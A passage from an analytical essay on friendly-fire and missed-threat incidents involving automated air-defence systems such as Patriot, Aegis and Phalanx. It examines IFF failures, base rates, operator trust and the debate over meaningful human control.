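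Repairing transponders cannot replace a tighter profile, however, because some will always fail. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war. If the transponder had failed on one sortie in 1,000, the flight condition would have been the only part of the profile protecting the crew on about 41 sorties.

### The loss of the F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders changed the firing procedure. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before firing.

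On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18C jets were flying south from Baghdad towards their carrier. CNA (2018), a report from an American defence research organisation, says an E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was tracking them too, but did not link its tracks to the E-3's and listed the jets as unknown. It then classed one jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.

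The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how the mistake spread. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected a missile, and its crew concluded that they were the target. Each report made the others' operators more confident. But both batteries were tracking the same jet with the same kind of system, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. The three matching reports were therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones would have been. If independent reports each had a 1 per cent chance of error, all three would be wrong once in a million cases.

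An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to be made ready. Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The Washington Post says the centre gave an order to fire two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Riggs (2004), a television journalist who had travelled with the battalion, reports in *Blue On Blue* that the crew could have called up the target's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a missile. The Patriots launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery then saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to that of a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time. They waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived.

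It is still unclear what the first battery's radar had picked up. CNA and Central Command say the system mistook the jet for a missile, and Hawley said the same in 2007. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the Patriot missile found the F/A-18 when it searched for its target. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had little evidence to settle the question.

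### Two errors in a million observations

Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot fire units were operating. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which is plausible because 60 units that each saw every sortie once would make about 2.5 million observations.

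On a cautious assumption of one million observations, two errors give an error rate of 0.0002 per cent, which would be excellent for almost any classifier. But Hawley's 2007 review counts only 11 engagements by American units, so two errors mean that 18 per cent of those engagements were false. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses this contrast to argue that even a very unlikely failure becomes hard to avoid with enough exposure.

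The two figures answer different questions. The first gives the chance that an observation of a friendly aircraft leads to a shot. The second gives the chance that a shot is at a friendly aircraft, and it depends on the base rate:

share of engagements that are false = F × e / (F × e + T × h)

Here F is the number of observations of friendly aircraft, e is the error rate, T is the number of real missiles and h is the share of them that the guard engages. In Iraq, F × e was 2 and T × h was 9. Designers can lower e, but T depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. In the table, the two errors stay fixed and only T changes.

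| Real missiles engaged | False engagements | Share of engagements that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The bottom row is closer to the war Patriot was built for. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly aircraft flew over 4,000 sorties for every missile engaged. To get the false share down to 1 per cent with only nine real missiles, the error rate would have had to fall 22-fold, to about one in 11 million.

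Separating the two kinds of target makes the result look even worse. Ten of the 11 engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those was false. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was the one that destroyed the Tornado. Iraq may not have fired any anti-radiation missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* lists two models of missile, some rockets and one cruise missile among the weapons Iraq launched, but no anti-radiation missiles. These usually come from aircraft, and according to Central Command, cited in UPI (2003), no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. If Iraq fired none, T is zero for this kind of target, and every engagement of one is false however low the error rate.

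Both percentages are rough. With only 11 engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false share runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The million observations were not independent, because a radar detects the same jet many times and errors cluster where several conditions coincide, such as a silent transponder and a descending flight path. Scharre thinks the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could well have recurred.

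### The case for breadth

There was a good reason for the broad criteria. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, points out that the Army sends Patriot units all over the world, so they have to recognise anti-radiation missiles with very different flight characteristics. An enemy may also have bought or modified a missile that no intelligence service has noticed, and a narrow profile could let that missile through on the first day of a war.

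Even a familiar enemy can change weapons. Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War but none in 2003, so a threat profile fitted too closely to the earlier war would have covered the wrong missile.

A missed missile could also have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did. Intelligence briefings had warned the battalion that Iraq might fire chemical warheads near Karbala, where the F/A-18 was lost. Riggs reports that Army commanders credited Patriot's first interception of the war with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. An anti-radiation missile might kill only a few people, but destroying the radar would leave everyone the battery was defending exposed to the next ballistic missile.

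Suppose that narrowing the profile would save a crew of two from a false engagement, but would add a probability q of missing an attack that kills 200 people. If q were above 1 per cent, narrowing would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented. Few intelligence services could be 99 per cent sure that their list of an enemy's weapons was complete.

But a q that large requires more than an incomplete list. The enemy would also have to fire an unlisted missile that fell outside the narrower profile, got through and killed that many people. With Iraq's aircraft on the ground, q was probably well below 1 per cent for anti-radiation missiles, though planners could not have been sure of that before the war.

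False engagements can also lead to missed threats later. Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

### A profile fitted to the theatre

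The British board's proposal might well have saved the Tornado. Commanders could have gone further and disabled the anti-radiation missile category while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, then restored it if aircraft took off. In comments to UPI, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot had been targeting aircraft at all.

A theatre-specific profile is much less likely to have saved the F/A-18. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, so any profile fitted to its weapons had to include them. A tighter ballistic-missile profile might have excluded the jet if its measured speed or path differed from those of Iraq's missiles, but not if the system had created a convincing false track. A Pentagon official suggested to UPI that Patriot could be set never to target aircraft. That setting would not have helped, because the system had already classed the jet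 as something other than an aircraft.

A theatre-specific profile also has to reach the batteries and stay up to date. The crew that shot down the Tornado had gone to war without some of its IFF codes, and a late change to the profile could also have failed to reach it. A unit that later moved to another region with the Iraq profile still loaded might miss a weapon that the worldwide criteria would have covered.

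### More operator control

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but people were involved in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders had put the launchers on standby, which added a human step, and the order to end the standby triggered the launch.

Operators also prevented many mistakes. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, including 15 that appeared at once on one battery's screen the day after the F/A-18 was lost. The crew had authority to shoot but held fire because they did not trust the system. If there were 300 false tracks and 15 real missiles, fewer than one missile symbol in 20 was real. Crews must have dismissed nearly all the false tracks, or there would have been far more false engagements. Scharre adds that people could stop the system after each shootdown,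 whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft.

More time to check a target may help operators more than another button would. UPI describes a simulation from the 1990s in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds within Patriot's range, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing cut friendly fire by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. This supports the British board's view that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But the simulation dealt with aircraft. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, a 60-second wait would have used up all the time the crew had. Ballistic missiles leave even less time, so such a wait would be impossible.

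Later evidence on operator control is discouraging. Hawley's 2007 review describes a test of new Patriot software and a new command centre meant to give operators a better picture of the airspace. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still too frequent. The crews were poorly trained for the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the new design. Friendly fire has also involved systems other than Patriot. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Investigators called the incident entirely avoidable.

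### Safe return corridors

The Defense Science Board also called for safe return corridors, routes set aside for friendly aircraft on their way home. A corridor does not depend on a working transponder, so it might have protected the Tornado. The jet had followed the published speed and height for its return, but the British board found that the procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

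CNA lists the decision not to set up return corridors among the missed chances to prevent the F/A-18's loss. White had written home about "airborne highways" that would keep aircraft clear of Patriot, so some routes did exist, but it is unclear whether they covered his return.

Corridors protect only the aircraft that stay inside them, and a pilot who is short of fuel or avoiding enemy fire may have to leave. When friendly jets strayed into missile zones in a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries "fired" on them half the time with IFF and radio jammed, and 6 per cent of the time with IFF working. An enemy aircraft could also use a corridor to approach safely, although this would have been a small risk in Iraq.

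A corridor might not have stopped Patriot from firing at the F/A-18, because a real ballistic missile can also pass through a corridor, and the system would still have to engage anything there that it classed as one. But if Hawley is right that the track was false, a well-placed corridor could have saved White by keeping the jet away from the area where the Patriot missile began searching for its target.

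## Keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the definition

A return corridor is one of several exclusions that commanders can add to a target profile to protect aircraft that might otherwise match it. The table compares five common exclusions.

| Exclusion | What it shows | How it fails | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded IFF reply | The aircraft holds the current friendly code | Dead transponder, missing codes, broken equipment on the guard's side | Aircrew, the guard's crew and whoever issues the codes |
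| Civil transponder | Something is transmitting a civilian identity | Switched off, imitated, or unread by the guard | Airlines and air traffic controllers |
| Flight corridor | The object is where friendly aircraft should be | Aircraft stray, enemies use it, or the guard has the wrong map | Airspace planners and every unit that can fire |
| No-fire sector | Nothing about the object | A real attack comes through the sector | The guard's crew |
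| Shared tracking data | Another unit has identified the object | The link drops, or the guard attaches the identity to the wrong track | Every unit on the network |

Corridors and no-fire sectors work only if the guard system has accurate data on its own position and heading. On a ship, a sector that stops the gun from hitting the mast must turn with the ship, while one that protects an air route must stay fixed on the map, so the software needs a correct heading at all times.

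Airliners carry transponders that answer air traffic control radar, and most also broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. Anyone with a cheap receiver can read these unencrypted signals, and an enemy can imitate them, so they identify civilian aircraft more reliably in peacetime than in war.

NATO ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities over networks such as Link 16. The receiving unit has to match each report to a track on its own radar. If the positions differ too much, one aircraft can appear as two objects, one friendly and one unknown.

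### What silence means

IFF questions and answers travel on different frequencies. In the encrypted military version, the interrogator and the transponder need the same secret key, which armed forces change regularly. An aircraft without the key cannot produce a valid answer, so a valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

IFF cannot confirm that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder or outdated codes also gives no valid reply. A rule that treats the lack of a reply as hostile would allow an equipment fault to justify an attack.

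The fault can also be on the guard's side, which is worse. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft pass a ship, that 10 are hostile, and that 2 per cent of the friendly ones fail to answer. About 30 aircraft are then silent, including the 10 hostile ones, and a rule of firing at silent aircraft would cause about 20 false engagements. If the ship's interrogator breaks, all 1,000 are silent and the same rule would cause 990. The operator may see the same "no reply" in both cases.

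### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two long-range missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. According to Air Force Times, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

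The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation of the ship's equipment. IFF had several intermittent faults. Some replies on the screen were out of date, encrypted replies sometimes failed to appear, and others did not match the tracks shared by the group's ships. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. As a result, several checks that should have backed one another up in excluding friendly aircraft were weak on the same night.

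The jets appeared as "unknown", not as hostile. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If the IFF had been working and all friendly aircraft had landed, an unknown object approaching the carrier could hardly have been a friend. The first jet was identified as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Press accounts do not make clear whether software or a sailor first applied that label, but the commanding officer decided to fire.

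The investigators judged the decision wrong given the information available to the captain. Some correct information was circulating. At about the time of the launches, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

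U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the loss to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. The summary does not mention IFF, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use. Working IFF would probably have saved the jet, and a watch crew that knew IFF was broken might have saved it too. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so its crew had little chance to learn how the group's jets normally looked on its screens.

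A display could help by showing whether the system sent a query and got no reply or could not send one. Intermittent faults make this distinction hard to automate, but crews can simply check whether aircraft they know to be friendly have also stopped replying. If they have, the fault is probably on the ship.

### The frigate Hessen, February 2024

Ten months earlier, the German frigate Hessen had fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the same sea. This time the aircraft really was not identifying itself, because its transponder was off. Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024) quotes a US defence official confirming that the drone was targeted. Sources give different dates for the incident, from 25 to 27 February.

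The crew tried to clarify the drone's identity with US forces but failed, according to The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*. Hessen was sailing under an EU mandate, outside the command and communications structure of the US-led mission, as The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* explains. The German naval publication marineforum reports that nobody had registered the drone's flight either.

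So the crew had an accurate display of an unidentified object and decided to treat it as hostile. The failed enquiry added little to the case for doing so, though they may have felt that it did. An American drone outside the European mission's plans would probably both stay silent and be unknown to the people the Germans could reach, so the two missing answers had a common cause.

The decision is still easier to defend than the one on Gettysburg. The Houthis were attacking ships with drones, Hessen shot down two of them soon afterwards, and the Reaper had nobody on board. No exclusion for friendly aircraft prevented the shots, and the drone survived because both missiles missed. DW's *Red Sea crisis* cites the German military's initial assessment, which attributed the misses to a technical fault aboard the frigate that the crew quickly corrected.

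### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Iranian air defence crews were expecting a counter-attack. A unit with an SA-15 short-range missile system shot the airliner down and killed all 176 people on board.

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the mistake to the crew's failure to realign the system properly with north after the unit moved. As a result, every bearing on the operator's screen was 107 degrees too large (105 in Iran's final report). The airliner had just left the airport and was to the south-east, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the screen showed it to the south-west, at 250 degrees, where a missile coming from Iraq might appear. The published course figures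 differ from this by about four degrees, which is too little to affect the explanation.

In the notation of the ship-gun tests, the misalignment rotated the position **r** and the velocity **v** by the same angle, so the distance, the speed, the dot product **r** · **v** and the closest approach d did not change. The airliner really was flying roughly towards the unit, and a test of motion alone would have given the same result on a correctly aligned system. An object climbing out of an international airport is almost certainly an airliner, but the operator could not use that rule to exclude this one because the misalignment made it seem to come from somewhere else.

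The operator himself then classed the object as a threat, although its height was unaffected by the error and normal for a departing airliner, and its civil transponder was working. Some SA-15 models have IFF equipment that can query such transponders, but it is unclear whether this one did. He tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. His instructions forbade him to fire without contact, but he fired 20 seconds after the attempted report, about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, and launched a second missile 30 seconds later. The Iranian investigators concluded that the airliner would have survived if any one of these events had not happened.

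A Canadian forensic team agreed that the system was probably misaligned but found that this alone should not have led to a shootdown. Its report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), notes that four other airliners left the airport after the unit's reported move. Each would also have appeared in the wrong place, and comparing just one with air traffic data would have exposed the error. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which could explain why nobody noticed. The Canadian team thinks the unit was probably operating all along.

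Canada and Iran at least agree on the alignment error, though neither is disinterested. Canada lost 55 citizens and relied partly on classified information, while Iran investigated itself and left the military's conduct outside the scope of its final report.

Iran had also chosen weak exclusions, even though a US warship had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Controllers cleared four airways near the Iraqi border but kept Tehran's airspace open. The only protective measure that covered Flight 752 was military approval before take-off. The military gave it 17 minutes before the aircraft left the ground, so somebody in the air defence network knew about the flight. The Canadian team could not establish whether that information reached the missile unit. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers without relying on the radar's alignment, the radio link or the operator's judgement.

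### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Friendly fire has apparently destroyed at least four American fighters in the current war with Iran, but the evidence does not show that a ground-based system shot down any of them. Three F-15Es crashed over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. That phrase could cover fighters as well as missile batteries. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti jet.

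The fourth aircraft, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it. The Pentagon has announced it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

On 28 September 2025, after a series of unexplained drone sightings, soldiers at Denmark's Borris firing range fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026) describes evidence from the Danish broadcaster TV2 that the target may have been a passenger plane, which would contradict the military's account. No automated guard was involved. If TV2 is right, the plane was probably broadcasting its identity the whole time, but that could protect it only if the soldiers had a receiver and checked it.

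### Why close-in guns usually have no IFF

Designers probably leave IFF off a close-in gun because the answer would rarely change the decision. The gun is meant to stop missiles, which carry no transponder, and once an object is 2 km away at missile speed, nobody has time to find out why it didn't reply. The ship's main IFF equipment has normally queried the object much further out. A separate interrogator on the mount would also need its own codes and maintenance. Speed is not a convincing reason, since a query and reply take a tiny fraction of a second.

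Crews instead keep the gun out of automatic mode and rely on agreed approach routes and no-fire sectors. Some ships also use identifications from other equipment. Relying on these has the weakness seen in the Gettysburg incident, because a fault in the ship's IFF would mislead the crew whether they were using the long-range missiles or the gun.

While a gun is on hold for a returning jet, it also won't fire at a missile following the jet in, unless someone switches modes within seconds. But a crew that knows its gun cannot identify friendly aircraft at least has no reason to infer anything from the lack of a reply.

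## When the guard is armed and what people decide

Switching Phalanx out of automatic mode changes what it treats as a threat, even though its three tests stay the same. In manual mode, it still tracks an object that passes the tests and should sound an alarm, but a person has to fire. On standby, it neither tracks the object nor sounds an alarm, so nothing counts as a threat, even a missile about to hit the ship.

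### Stark, Hanit and Gravely

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out, found that the ship's Phalanx stayed on standby throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the first missile hit, and nobody had taken his place.

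The captain gave a different account three days after the attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile struck. According to the investigation, nobody had even put the gun in manual, and the captain reached the control room only after that hit. Sources in the Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* wondered why the gun had given no alarm and suspected a fault. The gun did have a badly connected wire, but a simpler explanation is that it was in standby.

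Stark's crew had enough warning to arm the gun. The officer in charge expected the jet to fly past, and when a sailor asked at 21:03 to radio a warning, the officer told him to wait. The jet turned towards the ship at about 21:05, four minutes before the first hit, but nobody noticed until it was firing at about 21:07. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Arming the gun late might not have been enough, because the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

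On 14 July 2006, a missile fired from the Lebanese shore hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship carried 64 Barak interceptor missiles and a Phalanx, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006). According to a Defense News report reposted on a StrategyPage forum, someone had deactivated Barak, while Phalanx and the decoy launcher worked but were on standby.

Israeli explanations changed. The day after the attack, Ynetnews reported that the navy had left automatic interception off because many Israeli aircraft were nearby and it knew of no missile threat. Globes' *Navy probe blames faulty intelligence for missile ship hit* (2006) describes an investigation that found nobody had "defined in advance" such a threat and that the crew had only 20 seconds to recognise one.

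A later inquiry under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the captain. The Jerusalem Post reports that he deactivated the Barak system. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, which also draws on Defense News, reports that he put several systems on standby, so it is unclear whether he or navy policy kept the gun off. Either way, the decision rested on a belief that no missile would come. According to Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, the navy considered a missile attack "imaginary and unfounded", although one officer had raised the possibility that morning.

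Maor's panel concluded that the ship should have stopped the missile. The head of the navy disagreed, because two other ships had detected it and their crews had mistaken it for Israeli jets. His argument is good for a defence that waits for a person's approval, but weaker for a gun in automatic mode, which would have applied its tests whatever the crew believed. The missile was fast, closing and on course to hit, so it would probably have met all three tests.

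The destroyer USS Gravely, whose Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile on 30 January 2024, had far more reason to expect an attack. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that American destroyers had been stopping such missiles at eight miles or more. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of about 1,100 km/h for one Houthi model. At that speed, a missile covers eight miles in just over 40 seconds. This one came within a mile of the ship, or five to six seconds from impact.

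Officials have not explained why the longer-range weapons failed to stop the Houthi missile. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a retired captain suggested that it may have flown too low for the radar to detect it early. The gun's operating mode is not public either. Someone had probably readied the gun beforehand, since there would have been almost no time once the missile was close.

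### Friends nearby or a missile inbound

A commander who arms the gun accepts some danger to friendly aircraft in return for less danger to the ship. The comparison resembles the one for a single rocket over a town, but it covers a whole day. Arming the gun saves lives on average when

q × s × L > n × e × M

On the left, q is the chance that a missile gets as far as the gun that day, s is the chance that arming the gun in advance prevents a hit, and L is the number of people a hit would kill. On the right, n is the number of friendly aircraft that come close that day, e is the chance that the gun shoots down any given one, and M is the number of people aboard each.

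Suppose that 20 two-seat jets pass each day and that an armed gun would shoot down one in 1,000 of them. Arming it would then cause an expected 0.04 deaths a day. If a hit on the ship would kill 37 people, as on Stark, and arming the gun would prevent half of such hits (s = 0.5), arming it saves more lives than it takes, on average, once the chance of an attack (q) exceeds about 1 in 460 a day. If a hit would kill four, as on Hanit, the threshold rises to 1 in 50. An officer who believes there is no chance of an attack will leave the gun off even when few friendly aircraft are around.

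Standby is a reasonable compromise if the crew can arm the gun after the first warning, which makes s small. The warning time must then be longer than the time someone needs to notice the warning, decide and throw the switch. Stark's crew had four minutes, which should have been enough, but they did not know about the turn for half of that time and the gun's operator was out of the room. Hanit's crew had 20 seconds and were not expecting a missile.

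The commander also has to know which mode the weapon is in. Hanit's captain did not know that Barak was off. On Stark, the captain and the officers on watch had different beliefs about the ship's level of readiness. The Patriot officer who readied his launchers in 2003 either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In all three cases, the threat definition in force differed from the one the person in charge had in mind.

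### An airliner that climbed

The missed threat before the attack on Stark led US commanders to widen their definition of a threat in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the US military revised its rules after the attack to stress that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". Separate instructions for the region labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

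Less than 14 months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after detecting the plane, the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

The crew first misidentified the aircraft. An operator had aimed his IFF equipment at the airport, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. He picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded only a civilian code from the airliner. One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labeled an F-14.

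Several of the crew then came to believe the aircraft was descending to attack. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what individual crew members remembered. A thousand feet is about 300 m.

| Moment | Aegis record | A crew member's recollection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 nautical miles away | Climbing, from 8,400 feet | Starting to descend |
| 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
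| Around the time of firing | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

A medical team that assisted the investigators proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who already expect an attack may reject data that do not fit and misread the rest. The sailor who gave most of the warnings about height had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14 and was reportedly shouting towards the end.

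Confusion over track numbers may also have contributed. In *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy, Cox (2018) explains that Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then replaced it with the number another ship was using. The old number passed to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, someone answered correctly that it was descending at 450 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same possibility. The speeds support it, because the investigation's log puts the American jet at 448 knots, close to what the crew remembered and well above the airliner's 380. The confusion is a less convincing explanation for the repeated reports from the sailor whose own console showed the airliner climbing.

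The officer advising the captain on air threats could have caught the error by glancing at the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," and that he knew those people to be reliable. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, partly because it was climbing steadily and did not react when he pointed a missile radar at it. Cox writes that the Sides captain kept this to himself because he assumed Vincennes had better information.

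Senior officers disagreed about how much the aircraft's reported height mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warning. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of the Vincennes had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, so he apparently still had doubts. The information reaching him got worse while he waited, whereas in the Patriot cases a delay would have given the crew or the software better information.

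### Long watches and trust in the display

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003 by believing the display too readily. Hawley began studying those shootdowns after Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching for rare events over long periods. He added that someone who has only been monitoring a system needs time to work out what is going on before taking over, which in air defence may use up all the time available.

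Trust makes the problem worse, because crews that go a long time without seeing an error start to skip checks. Hawley writes that the Army encouraged this after the 1991 Gulf War by teaching that the system was reliable. If a display raises one alert a week and is wrong once in 100 alerts, an operator would wait about two years on average to see the first error. Hawley also reports that Army personnel rules move people out of the job before they become truly proficient, so many would leave before they had any reason to doubt the display.

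Patriot's automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence a decision, short of overruling it. The mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles that was meant to fight at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and much more ambiguous tracks. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the military counts a "warm body" at the controls as human control.

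The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley writes that similar mistakes still happen in tests when events depart from the script. He recommends that crews practice on difficult cases and build trust in the system through experience, separately for each kind of situation. He does not want a person to approve every shot, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that supervised too closely.

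Hawley calls his report a mostly personal story, and he has some stake in being right because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. Research on automation in other fields supports his main findings. But Patriot crews in 2003 also dismissed hundreds of false missile tracks, which suggests that supervisors do contribute something.

### Is the operator's control meaningless?

Bode and Watts go further than Hawley in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied the human role in four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that in some situations human control has become effectively meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast and complex, and the term "human control" has come to mean less because each function that designers automate leaves operators with less to control.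 Bode and Watts describe the roles that remain as "minimal but impossibly complex".

They worry most that if armed forces treat this kind of supervision as normal, it could become the accepted standard before states agree on any law. They want a treaty to require operators to understand both how the system picks targets and the situation around it, and to be able to question its assessments and stop an attack.

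Their evidence is stronger on how supervision fails than on how often. They chose the four systems because something had gone wrong, and the news rarely covers a crew that correctly stops a false engagement. The catalogue also relies on public sources. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He also states the main claim more cautiously, saying operators appear to have lost their grasp of the situation "on certain occasions".

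Flight 655 fits only part of the argument. The warship's crew were under more pressure than they could handle, but they made the decision to fire themselves, and the machine's data were correct.

Defenders of these systems reply that a person has already exercised control by deciding where, when and against what the guard may fire. The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, gives the example of Aegis, which can run at four levels of autonomy. A commander chooses in advance which level applies to which kind of threat, depending partly on where the ship is. The commander's judgement therefore shapes every shot, even though no one approves each one. Davidovic sees no great moral difference between picking one target and describing a set of targets when the information is equally good.

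Bode and Watts reject the idea that strict limits are enough, and the Hanit and Vincennes incidents give their view some support. People had decided in advance to keep Hanit's defences off and to use the label "unknown assumed enemy", and both choices were wrong in the circumstances. Limits can only reflect what somebody knew or believed when they were set. An operator on the spot may know more, as the captain of Sides did.

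Davidovic also argues that a person in the loop can make results worse. The clearest cases are ship guns and tank protection systems, which cannot wait for approval. The argument is weak for robotic sentries, whose operators usually have more time.

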